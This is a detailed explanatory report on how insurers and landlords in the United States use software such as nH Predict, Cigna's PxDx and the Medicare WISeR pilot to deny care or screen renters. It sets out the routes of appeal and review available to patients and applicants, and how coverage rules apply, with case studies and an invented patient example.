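# Human review and appeal of automated decisions in insurance and rental housing

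## Who decides, and who can be asked to decide again

An automated decision is one that software makes by itself or influences so strongly that the person who signs it rarely departs from the software's output. Insurers use such software to help decide whether to pay for a treatment or repair, and landlords use it to screen rental applicants. The result often carries a person's name, but it is harder to find out whether that person considered the case and who can change the result afterwards. Most of the law and data on these questions come from the United States.

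### A patient and a renter

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, went into a nursing home to recover from a shattered left shoulder. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, reconstructed what happened next from her records. A program estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Medical notes from that month, June 2019, rated her pain at the top of the scale and recorded that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

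Security Health Plan was the insurer, responsible for any payment owed. NaviHealth was a contractor that managed nursing-home care for the insurer and owned nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million. NaviHealth's medical director was the doctor on the insurer's side, and the treating clinicians looked after Walter.

Two days before the denial (an insurer's refusal to cover or pay for all or part of what a patient requests), the medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it uses the tool only as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. Optum, the arm of UnitedHealth Group that runs the business (now renamed Home & Community Care), likewise told the trade outlet Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over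 documents in AI coverage denial case*, that qualified physicians decide medical necessity, not AI. The records in Walter's case show that the estimate was among the doctor's stated reasons, but they can't show how much it influenced the doctor, and the same gap appears in nearly every dispute of this kind.

Mary Louis applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a co-signer with a high credit score and a recommendation from her landlord of 17 years. Tenant screening companies sell landlords reports, scores or recommendations about applicants, and one of them, SafeRent Solutions, scored her too low. She lost the flat and moved into a more expensive one, according to *AI + Tenant Screening*, a briefing by The Leadership Conference, a US civil rights coalition.

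The parties are easy to confuse here too. The landlord owns the building and sets or buys the screening criteria. In a larger building, the applicant usually deals with an on-site manager, who takes the application and passes on the answer but may have no authority to change it. The screening company never meets the applicant, but its product may effectively decide the outcome. The lawsuit that Louis joined alleged that SafeRent itself tells the landlord, based on the score alone, whether an applicant is approved. Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff (2023) describe this allegation in *Digital Denials*, but they give one side's account, since their employer, the National Consumer Law Center, was co-counsel for the renters. SafeRent settled the case for $2.275 million.

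In both stories, the view of someone who knew the person (a nurse, a landlord of 17 years) conflicted with a figure calculated from other people's histories. This raises the questions of whose judgement counts under the rules, who reviews the decision when someone objects, and what evidence persuades the reviewer.

### The kinds of decision

A health insurer can review care before it begins (prior authorization), while the patient is receiving it (concurrent review), or after the bill arrives. Walter's denial came during concurrent review. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, notes that appeal rights are similar at all three stages. The practical consequences differ, because a patient refused beforehand may go without treatment, while a patient cut off midway has to leave the facility or run up a debt.

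The insurer checks each request against coverage criteria, the written rules found in law, policy terms and clinical guidelines. The main criterion is usually medical necessity, meaning whether the care is appropriate enough for the patient's condition to be covered. Insurers call the check for medical necessity "utilization review". Some denials are made on other grounds, such as when the policy excludes the treatment altogether, and a doctor's letter about how ill the patient is won't address the reason for those denials.

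A landlord can accept an applicant, refuse them, or accept them on worse terms, such as a higher deposit. If a screening report contributed to a refusal or to worse terms, US law requires the landlord to send the applicant an adverse action notice saying so.

### The kinds of health cover

Which appeal a patient can use depends more on the legal type of the health plan than on the illness or the insurer named on the insurance card.

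*Medicare Advantage* plans are private plans that deliver Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. They covered more than 31 million people when Ross and Herman wrote. Disputes go through a five-stage federal appeals process, which is how a case like Walter's can reach a judge.

In *Medicaid managed care*, private plans deliver Medicaid under contract to a state. Federal rules set the appeal process, and some state standards also apply.

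*Marketplace plans* are health insurance policies that people buy for themselves through the exchanges created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The law set federal minimum standards for appeals within the insurer and gave everyone with private health insurance, including insurance through a job, the right to appeal to a reviewer outside the insurer.

*ERISA plans* are private employers' benefit plans, governed by the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 and overseen by the US Department of Labor. An employer can buy insurance for its staff, or it can pay the claims itself and hire an insurer only to handle the paperwork. Most workers with cover through a job are in the second kind of plan, called "self-insured". According to KFF, ERISA generally exempts these plans from state insurance law and probably overrides state rules on AI in claims review too. A state law requiring a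 clinician to make the denial may therefore protect only one of two neighbours who carry cards from the same company.

### How widely insurers and landlords use the software

The most quoted figure for insurers is that 84% of responding health insurers (78 of 93) were using AI or machine learning "in some capacity" (NAIC, 2025). It comes from a survey that regulators in 16 states ran between November 2024 and January 2025, covering companies that were large nationally or significant in one of the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners published the results in May 2025.

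"In some capacity" covers many uses, including fraud detection and marketing. The full report, NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, gives separate figures for prior authorization. Of 76 companies answering about individual policies, 52 (68%) used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, including 29 already using it. For denial, the total was nine (12%), including four already using it. The report's summary says that 12% "use" AI to deny, which is an overstatement because that figure includes companies that were only planning or exploring it.

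On the other hand, the survey covered only individual, group and student insurance, which excludes Medicaid, self-insured employer plans and Medicare Advantage, where Walter's case arose. It also left out scorecards that apply fixed rules, although a fixed rule can refuse a claim just as automatically as one learned from data. The 84% figure is therefore good evidence that the technology is common among insurers, but poor evidence of how often it refuses anyone.

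The best official estimate for landlords is less exact. *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance, concludes that most landlords use screening reports. It infers this partly from a 2022 national survey in which 68% of renters had paid application fees, which landlords typically spend on screening. Industry surveys give higher figures. Multifamily Executive's *Background Checks Are Top Tier for Tenant Screening* reports 88% of 700 respondents in a poll by RentRedi, which sells software to landlords. The Leadership Conference's figure of "more than 90 percent" comes from a 2017 survey by TransUnion, which sells the reports. The true share may well be about nine in ten, but both companies have a commercial interest in the result.

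Landlords who buy a screening report don't always follow it. TechEquity, a California advocacy group, surveyed about 400 landlords in the state for *Screened Out of Housing* (2024). Almost two-thirds received a score or recommendation, and 37% said they followed it without further discretion, while 60% said they reviewed it individually. TechEquity describes these scores as AI-generated, which probably gives the vendors too much credit, since the survey asked landlords what they received and not how the vendor produced it. Whether the landlord used any discretion matters more to a refused applicant than what kind of software produced the score.

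### Five kinds of recourse

People who want a decision changed often say they will "appeal", a word that covers at least five different ways to challenge a decision. Choosing the wrong one can waste weeks, during which a flat may go to somebody else.

| Route | Who decides | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | The company holding the record | The company must fix an error in its file; the landlord need not decide again |
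| Reconsideration | The insurer or landlord that refused | A reversal takes effect; a second refusal leaves the first in place |
| Independent review | A reviewer outside the insurer | Normally binds the insurer |
| Complaint to a regulator | A public agency | Can bind the company; often leaves the individual decision alone |
| Lawsuit | A court | Binds the parties, subject to appeal |

**Correcting data.** A dispute is a demand that a screening company check and correct what it holds. It has some force against the company. The CFPB found that most screeners appear to pull court records automatically and generally check them by hand only when someone disputes them or a landlord asks, because a manual check can cost seven times as much. But the landlord is a different party. Wu and colleagues surveyed lawyers, advocates and counsellors who help renters, and 86% had seen landlords ignore a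 pending dispute and reject the applicant anyway. (That is the share who had ever seen it happen, not the share of disputes that end that way, and advocates mostly meet the cases that went badly.)

Renters may also not know whom to write to. TechEquity asked some 1,000 renters which party had screened them, and 3% named a screening company while 76% named their landlord or property manager. Nearly half of the advocates in the Wu survey said private landlords rarely or never sent the adverse action notice, which ought to tell renters whom to contact.

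A person affected by a decision can ask the body that made it to reconsider. In health insurance, patients have a legal right to an internal appeal, in which the insurer reviews its own denial. A refused renter can also ask the landlord to reconsider, but in the private market the landlord can generally say no. For human review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. Even then, the reviewer may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

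Independent review of a private health insurance denial is called external review, and is done by a body separate from the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal goes to an outside organisation, then to an administrative law judge, who usually hears the case by phone or video, and then to the Medicare Appeals Council. A case can reach federal court only after these stages. A patient who "went before a judge" may therefore have had an administrative hearing without suing anyone.

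An independent judge can still rule against the patient. Dolores Millam, a Wisconsin woman with a broken leg whom Ross and Herman also followed, lost twice before a judge ruled fully in her favor. The ruling came a few weeks after she left the nursing home with a bill of almost $40,000. KFF Health News describes another patient, Sullivan, who also lost twice. The judge at her hearing sided with UnitedHealthcare even though the company sent nobody. Renters in the private market have no general equivalent to these appeals short of going to court.

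A person can complain to a regulator, which polices the company's conduct and may or may not help the person who complained. *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how federal agencies divide this work in housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development investigates discrimination complaints and tries to broker a settlement before it brings a charge or dismisses the case. It can also refer matters to the Justice Department. The Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforce the accuracy rules against screening companies. The CFPB received about 26,700 complaints related to screening between January 2019 and September 2022, about 17,200 of them about inaccurate information.

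For health cover, the agency again depends on the plan. The Department of Labor handles ERISA plans, federal Medicare officials handle Medicare Advantage, and the state insurance department handles most policies people buy themselves. Individuals occasionally receive money. KFF reports that the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, and that the settlement created a fund for the people affected.

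In a lawsuit, a court can award damages and force a company to open its files, which no appeal reviewer is likely to do, but lawsuits are slow. The family of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, joined other patients and their estates in suing UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in 2023 over the use of nH Predict. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed that September, the companies deny liability and note that the court has dismissed most of the claims. They add that it has not certified a class, so the case covers only the named plaintiffs for now. But the plaintiffs have obtained an order for documents, and Becker's reports that UnitedHealth must hand over its policies and procedures for claims of this kind going back to January 2017.

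## How software produces a health insurance denial

Software and people handle alternating stages of the process that leads to a denial letter. The table shows these stages for a typical prior authorization request. A claim sent in after treatment goes through most of the same stages.

| Stage | Who acts | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The treating clinician's office | The codes, notes and test results that the insurer receives |
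| Plan check | Software or non-clinical staff | Mistakes about membership or about what the plan includes |
| Sorting | Software | Nothing yet: the program approves the request or refers it to staff |
| Medical review | Usually a nurse, then a medical director | The result: the director can approve or deny |
| Letter | Staff, sometimes working from a template | The wording |

The best source on the sorting stage is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The subcommittee's majority staff wrote it from more than 280,000 pages of documents supplied by UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee looked at a model that divided requested procedures into "auto approved" and "force pended", which meant staff had to review them. The model's weights included three factors that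 described the service rather than the patient: how often the company already denied it, its potential for fraud or waste, and the money an automatic approval would save on reviewers.

All three insurers told the subcommittee that their software could only approve requests and sent the rest to a human. That may well be accurate, but someone still has to set how readily the software approves. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many requests the company wanted to deny, which company documents called "Mistake" approvals. In 2022 CVS also shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

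The information on a reviewer's screen varies. A second UnitedHealthcare tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed the nurse or doctor to passages in the records that seemed relevant and cut six to ten minutes from each review. According to the committee's minutes, the tool was "never a valid source" for an approval or denial, and the reviewer was responsible for checking the evidence. CVS reviewers could see the software's recommendation in the file, though CVS said it did not direct them to read or rely on it.

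A patient may learn little about the review from the denial letter, because even a detailed explanation may be template text written before the patient fell ill. Humana gave its reviewers templates for explaining decisions, and when it revised them in 2019, a lead medical director called some of the new wording "important for denial purposes" because it would help Humana uphold a denial on appeal.

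### Matching codes: Cigna's PxDx

The simplest design checks each claim against a list. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), lists tests and treatments along with the illnesses for which the company accepts each one. When a claim arrives, the software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. If the pair isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial, and a medical director signs off on the denial in a batch with others.

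ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described the system in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

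Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they never stop anyone from getting care. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to give details.

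The documents are hard to reconcile with that answer. Former Cigna doctors said the monthly figures in the company's spreadsheet were all denials, and Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviews those claims. In a 2014 presentation, Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it was then paying for "without review". It estimated that the change would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. The number of claims PxDx approved over the same period remains unknown, so the 300,000 denials don't give a denial rate.

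Muney argues that the list catches claims Cigna had a right to refuse all along, and that opening every file would cost more than many of the bills. He may be right about many of these claims. But a code mismatch has several possible causes. The treatment may be useless for that illness, the clinic may have typed the wrong code, or the patient may have a good reason for the test that no code expresses. A reviewer can only tell which by reading the file.

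Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary in a letter bearing Dopke's signature. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer read the records and reversed the denial seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial.

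PxDx does not require machine learning. A person signs off on each result and has the formal power to change it, but lacks the information and time to do so.

### Predicting a stay: nH Predict

NaviHealth's nH Predict uses a forecast to estimate how long a patient, such as an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder, should stay in a nursing home, which a fixed list can't determine. Ross and Herman reported that it uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in its database. It then produces an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. The Senate subcommittee obtained one of its printouts, apparently Frances Walter's, with an expected stay of 16.6 days based on "similar patients".

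A naviHealth care coordinator runs nH Predict, often before the patient has left hospital. According to notes to a January 2022 presentation, the coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement and then, for members of the health plan, issues the authorization. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document is wrong if it implies that the algorithm decided who got into a nursing home, and nobody has established who wrote the notes. During the stay, the coordinator can compare the patient's progress with the predicted discharge date, but a doctor must decide any denial on medical grounds. UnitedHealth maintains that the forecast is only a guide.

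Families need to know roughly when a patient will come home, and a forecast based on millions of past stays is probably better than a guess. But the forecast describes a group. Some of the patients behind a 16.6-day figure stayed much longer, and the figure doesn't show whether this patient will too. Pain, a fall in the second week or having no one at home to help can all slow a recovery. If the reviewer treats the forecast date as the end of the need for care, patients who recover slowly lose cover on the basis of other people's faster recoveries.

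Staff targets make employees more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations. In later articles that the subcommittee cites, Ross and Herman reported that UnitedHealth set performance goals that included keeping closely to the algorithm's recommendations. An employee with such a goal has a personal reason not to argue for more days of care than the algorithm recommends, regardless of the company's policy on clinical judgement. The subcommittee warned that this kind of informal pressure is unlikely to show up in computer code or official communications. The lawsuits over nH Predict may produce better evidence of how managers used it.

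### The Senate's figures on care after hospital

The subcommittee also collected denial rates for post-acute care (nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals that take patients after an ordinary hospital stay), which insurers don't normally publish. UnitedHealthcare's rate rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase didn't show in the published total because the denial rate for all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. For nursing homes alone, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed nursing home care for the insurer.

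The figures don't show how much of the rise from 10.9% to 22.7% came from automation, because UnitedHealthcare was changing several things at once. In 2021 it was considering the sorting model, bringing in the tool that finds evidence, and handing post-acute care to naviHealth, which brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software. The pandemic also affected the figures, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 and some insurers suspended prior authorization in places. The mix of facilities doesn't explain the rise, since nursing homes made up about 83% of the requests in both years.

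The other two insurers offer a rough comparison, and it complicates the story.

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing homes | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, nursing homes | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, nursing homes | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its nursing-home denial rate ended the period slightly lower than it began. CVS denied nearly one request in five throughout. Across all three kinds of facility, CVS denied about 26% of requests in 2022 and Humana about 25%, so UnitedHealthcare's surge brought it close to its competitors. The similar rates don't justify the denials, but they suggest that an insurer can reach a high denial rate in more than one way. Humana's denials for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which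 it stressed to its reviewers how much these hospitals cost, although part of that rise was a return to the 2019 level.

These rates count refusals to admit a patient, so the rise to 22.7% can't measure how often nH Predict cut a stay short. Walter's insurer approved her admission and then stopped paying, and the use of nH Predict is best documented for decisions to stop paying.

The most direct evidence that software affected denials is in the committee minutes of April 2021. Early testing of the sorting model had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against the request that the first reviewers had missed. Clinicians still made the decisions in that test, but they denied requests more often with the software than without it. The minutes don't include the size of the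 increase or establish whether the extra denials were correct. The subcommittee called its data troubling whether software or human discretion was behind the decisions, and the figures support little more than that.

### Sorting requests: Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, seldom required doctors to get approval in advance. That changed in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and some skin substitutes for wounds. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who for years had driven two and a half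 hours every quarter for a spinal steroid injection. In February he arrived and learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

A private technology company handles the reviews in each state. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient and then send in the claim, which the company reviews before Medicare pays. Either way, the Medicare contractor that processes the payment follows the company's decision.

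The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wants software to approve requests automatically "wherever possible". CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it as often as they like, but can ask to speak to a reviewing clinician only when resubmitting. A formal appeal requires a denied claim, so a patient who wants to appeal must have the treatment first and risk paying for it.

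GAO notes that the ordinary contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, whereas WISeR companies earn a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refused request on Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The company gets one payment per patient per service, and loses it if a resubmission or an appeal reverses the refusal.

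The share is 10% to 20%, according to an American Hospital Association letter reported by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff. At a rate of 15%, leaving the discount aside, the company earns $150 if its refusal of a $1,000 service stands. A poor quality score would reduce that by $7.50 to $15, judging by CMS records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained by suing the agency. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company, and the company bears the cost of every resubmission, so it has some reason to avoid wrong refusals. But if a patient gives up after a wrong refusal, the company keeps the fee unless an audit catches the mistake.

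The first results are incomplete. EFF's records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that CMS says should take 72 hours. Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was, so early approval rates in Ohio might not have reflected any review.

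Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS also complained, sending critical letters to four of the six companies between January and March. One company had sent out no decision letters. Virtix had sent some that were blank or incomplete, and CMS wrote that the company's denial patterns raised questions. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

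In Texas, WISeR initially approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% "after human review", according to a Washington Post analysis reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). If "human review" means the clinician's check before a refusal goes out, people approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. If it means a second attempt after a refusal, many patients waited for an approval they could have had at once. The analysis compares both figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but the comparison isn't fair because CMS picked the WISeR services on suspicion of misuse.

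Innovaccer's own figures, in slides for the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026), show that by August it had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80%. It had also dismissed about 22%, for reasons such as the service or provider falling outside the pilot, and was waiting for medical records on another 15%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the 80% presumably refers to cases it had decided. If so, about half of all logged cases had been approved.

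The 15% matter because a request that meets the criteria can be denied if records are missing. CMS asks for recent visit notes, test results and treatment history as needed, and a reviewer who doesn't have them can't find that the patient meets the criteria. In Ohio, records sent by mail sometimes didn't arrive. Innovaccer reported large volumes of returned mail and said it no longer accepts medical records by mail, although CMS lists regular mail among the backup options its companies should be able to offer. A denial for a missing scan looks much like a denial on the merits, but the doctor can often resolve it by sending the scan.

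## When a doctor's judgement meets the terms of the policy

Some claims are denied because evidence, such as a scan, is missing. Others are denied because the insurer disagrees with the doctor about what the patient needs, or because of a policy term unrelated to the patient's health. A doctor's letter helps with only some of these denials.

| Question | What settles it | What a doctor's letter can do |
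|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover this kind of service? | The contract, and any law that overrides it | Usually nothing |
| Is the service medically necessary for this patient? | Clinical judgement, applied to the policy's definition | A great deal, if it addresses the definition |
| Are the facts right? | Records, tests and examinations | Often enough to settle the matter |

Ruth, an invented 66-year-old patient, breaks a hip. After surgery she moves to a nursing home for rehabilitation, and her insurer's software predicts that she will stay for 14 days. On day 13 her physical therapist writes that Ruth needs to stay for 24 days. She can walk about 15 feet with someone holding her and can't yet climb the three steps to her front door, but she is improving with daily therapy. The insurer stops paying after day 14.

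If the insurer stopped paying because somebody recorded that Ruth walks unaided, the therapist's notes can correct the mistake. If the insurer's doctor thinks she would recover just as well at home, the therapist can explain why she wouldn't. But if her policy covers only 14 days of rehabilitation a year, Ruth has no cover for day 15, even if the therapist is right about everything, because the limit is a term of the contract rather than a prediction of how long she will need.

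Insurers may separate the questions in much the same way. *David Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (Anello, 2023), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes two processes at United Behavioral Health (UBH), a UnitedHealth business that manages mental health benefits. If the plan excluded the service, UBH issued an "administrative denial" without any clinical review. Clinicians reviewed only the remaining requests. An administrative denial may also leave the patient with fewer protections. According to KFF, almost all state laws on AI in claims review focus on decisions about medical necessity, and external review is generally open only for denials that involve medical judgement.

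The insurer's label isn't always right, though. A policy may exclude "custodial care", meaning help with daily living rather than treatment. Although this is a contract term, applying it means deciding whether the hour a therapist spends getting Ruth to the bathroom and back is help or treatment, and the therapist is well placed to answer. In the *Amended Remedies Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a later ruling in the UBH case, Judge Joseph Spero found that the company's guidelines defined custodial care too broadly and "improvement" too narrowly. So a letter can occasionally defeat an exclusion by showing that it doesn't describe the care.

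### Reading a medical-necessity clause

Plans word the clause differently. A simplified version, assembled from terms in Anello's opinion, would cover a service only if the administrator, in its discretion, decides that it is consistent with generally accepted standards of care, lasts no longer than effective treatment requires, and is the least costly alternative. A real plan may contain only some of these conditions.

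"Generally accepted standards of care" refers to what the profession does, which may differ from what a particular doctor prefers. A doctor can address the phrase by citing the relevant specialty's guideline and explaining how the patient fits it, but writing "in my opinion she needs it" doesn't really address it.

The condition about length would probably decide Ruth's case, and it depends on what "effective" means. She may have nearly finished therapy if the aim is for her to stand and walk a few steps, but not if the aim is for her to live at home without falling. The therapist needs to state the aim, because otherwise the reviewer will choose one.

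"Least costly alternative" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the cheapest option available or the cheapest one that works as well. Ruth's therapist should name the obvious cheaper option, a therapist visiting her at home, and explain why it would fail, perhaps because of the steps or because nobody would be there at night. The final phrase, about the administrator's discretion, can matter more in court than all the others, even though it looks like boilerplate.

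None of this wording specifies a number of days or a score. Reviewers with many cases need more definite criteria, so insurers write their own guidelines or license commercial ones. InterQual and MCG, the two best-known commercial sets in the United States, turn general language into specific conditions that a reviewer can check against a file, such as how much help a patient needs to walk or which treatments have already failed. A program like nH Predict goes beyond listing conditions and predicts a discharge date.

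A checklist makes it more likely that two similar patients will get the same decision, and one based on good trials may be better informed than a single doctor's habits. But each step from policy to guideline to checklist moves the reviewer further from the policy's terms. The policy refers to accepted standards, the guideline is somebody's account of them, and the reviewer may see only whether the patient meets the checklist's criteria. UBH applied the same guidelines across its plans without adjusting them to each plan's terms, and the people in the lawsuit may have belonged to as many as 3,000 plans.

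A denial letter may cite the guideline as if it were the policy. Spero's order states that UBH's guidelines "are not terms of the class members' plans", and the same reasoning would presumably apply to a licensed checklist that a plan doesn't adopt in its own text. A patient who doesn't meet the guideline may still meet the terms of the contract. That argument is easier to make against a checklist than against a program, since the patient can at least read the checklist. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of work by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, describes coverage algorithms as shielded from scrutiny by claims of trade secrecy.

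### Medicare Advantage: Medicare's criteria come first

Medicare Advantage plans have much less freedom to substitute their own tests. The main rule is section 422.101 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, found in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*. Paragraph (b) requires a plan to follow Medicare's national coverage determinations (decisions on whether Medicare covers a given service), the general conditions in Medicare law (including the requirements for nursing-home care), and the written coverage decisions of the area's Medicare contractor.

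A plan can add criteria of its own only when Medicare's are "not fully established". The rule allows for this in three situations:

- Medicare has a general provision, but the plan needs more detail to apply it consistently.
- A national or local decision explicitly leaves room for coverage beyond the uses it lists.
- Medicare has no applicable criteria at all.

In the first situation, the plan must also show that the extra criteria are highly likely to do patients more good than harm, including harm from delayed care. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to the plans dated 6 February, gives the example of the contrast dye used in some MRI scans. A plan that restricts the dye for patients with a known sensitivity to it would have to limit the restriction to those patients and weigh the reactions it prevents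 against the diagnoses it might delay.

The plan's evidence for a criterion must come from guidelines by specialist medical organisations, or from strong research such as large randomised trials and systematic reviews. If that evidence doesn't exist, CMS says the plan can't adopt the criterion, even where Medicare's own rules leave a gap. The plan must also publish its criteria, the evidence behind them and its reasons on a free public website.

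Under these conditions, a plan can't justify a criterion merely by pointing to a third party's product, such as InterQual or MCG, because CMS requires citations to the underlying guidelines or research. Patients may still have trouble finding this material. CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)* records complaints from a few commenters that plans still make their criteria difficult to find and access. CMS replied that requests to change the policy were outside the scope of that exercise, which was about data collection.

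Paragraph (c) of the rule requires a plan to base a medical-necessity decision on the permitted criteria, on whether the care is "reasonable and necessary" under Medicare law, and on the patient's history, clinical notes and physician recommendations. The plan's medical director must take part where appropriate. The reviewer therefore has to consider the treating doctor's opinion, but the paragraph does not make it decisive.

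CMS applied these requirements to software in the 2024 memo. A plan may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but the algorithm doesn't comply if it bases them on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or notes. A plan also can't use AI to change its published criteria over time or to apply criteria it hasn't published. For care after a hospital stay, software can predict how long a patient will stay in care, but the plan can't end cover on that prediction alone. Before it issues the notice ending cover, the plan must reassess the patient to establish that they will no longer need that level of care when the cover ends.

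If Ruth has a Medicare Advantage plan, the 14-day forecast isn't a lawful reason to stop paying. Someone must first reassess her and find that she no longer meets Medicare's test for nursing-home care, which is roughly that she needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility. The therapist's note from day 13 is strong evidence that she still meets the test. CMS says that in a fast appeal against this kind of cut-off, the plan must prove that ending cover is correct and explain in detail which criteria it applied. A general statement that Ruth has "met her goals" would do little to satisfy that requirement.

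The plan also can't justify a refusal on the grounds that home visits are cheaper. According to the memo, if the hospital doctor orders nursing-home care and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it, the plan can't refuse that care and redirect the patient elsewhere. The plan may offer an alternative, which the patient is free to accept.

But the therapist's figure of 24 days is also a forecast. The legal test applies to Ruth's condition when her cover ends, so a plan that reassesses her on day 19 and finds that she can climb stairs safely might be entitled to end cover then. Her therapist would do better to record every few days what Ruth can and can't do than to defend the 24-day forecast.

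The weak point in the guidance is the word "alone", because CMS doesn't specify how much influence a prediction may have once someone has also reassessed the patient. A nurse who has already seen the target date when visiting Ruth on day 13 may look for signs that Ruth is ready to leave, and the file would still contain the required reassessment. The guidance usefully makes the most blatant use of a prediction unlawful, but it is harder to enforce against a reviewer who agrees with the prediction every time.

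The new requirements took effect in January 2024, so they weren't in force when Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying in 2019. Her judge still found for her under the older rules. KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalise further rules, proposed in 2024, on bias and discrimination in the plans' use of AI.

### Employer plans: when courts defer to the insurer

Ruth is still working, so she might instead have cover through an ERISA plan. ERISA requires such a plan to give specific written reasons for a denial and a "full and fair review" of it. The law has no equivalent of Medicare's list of criteria, because employers mostly choose what their plans cover. KFF notes that federal officials haven't yet said what "full and fair" means when an insurer uses AI.

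If a patient sues, the judge also might not decide the medical question afresh. The leading case is *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), and the U.S. Supreme Court restated its principles in *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. Glenn* (2008). By default, a judge reviews the denial "de novo", without deferring to the plan. But if the plan gives its administrator discretion to decide who is eligible, the judge asks only whether the administrator abused that discretion, which in practice means whether the decision was reasonable. Many employers get this more lenient review by including a sentence in the plan that grants the discretion.

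If Ruth's plan doesn't contain the sentence, the judge would decide whether days 15 to 24 fell within the policy's definition of necessary care, and the therapist's detailed record might well outweigh a forecast based on other people. If it does, the judge could think Ruth needed all 24 days and still rule against her, because a reasonable insurer might have disagreed.

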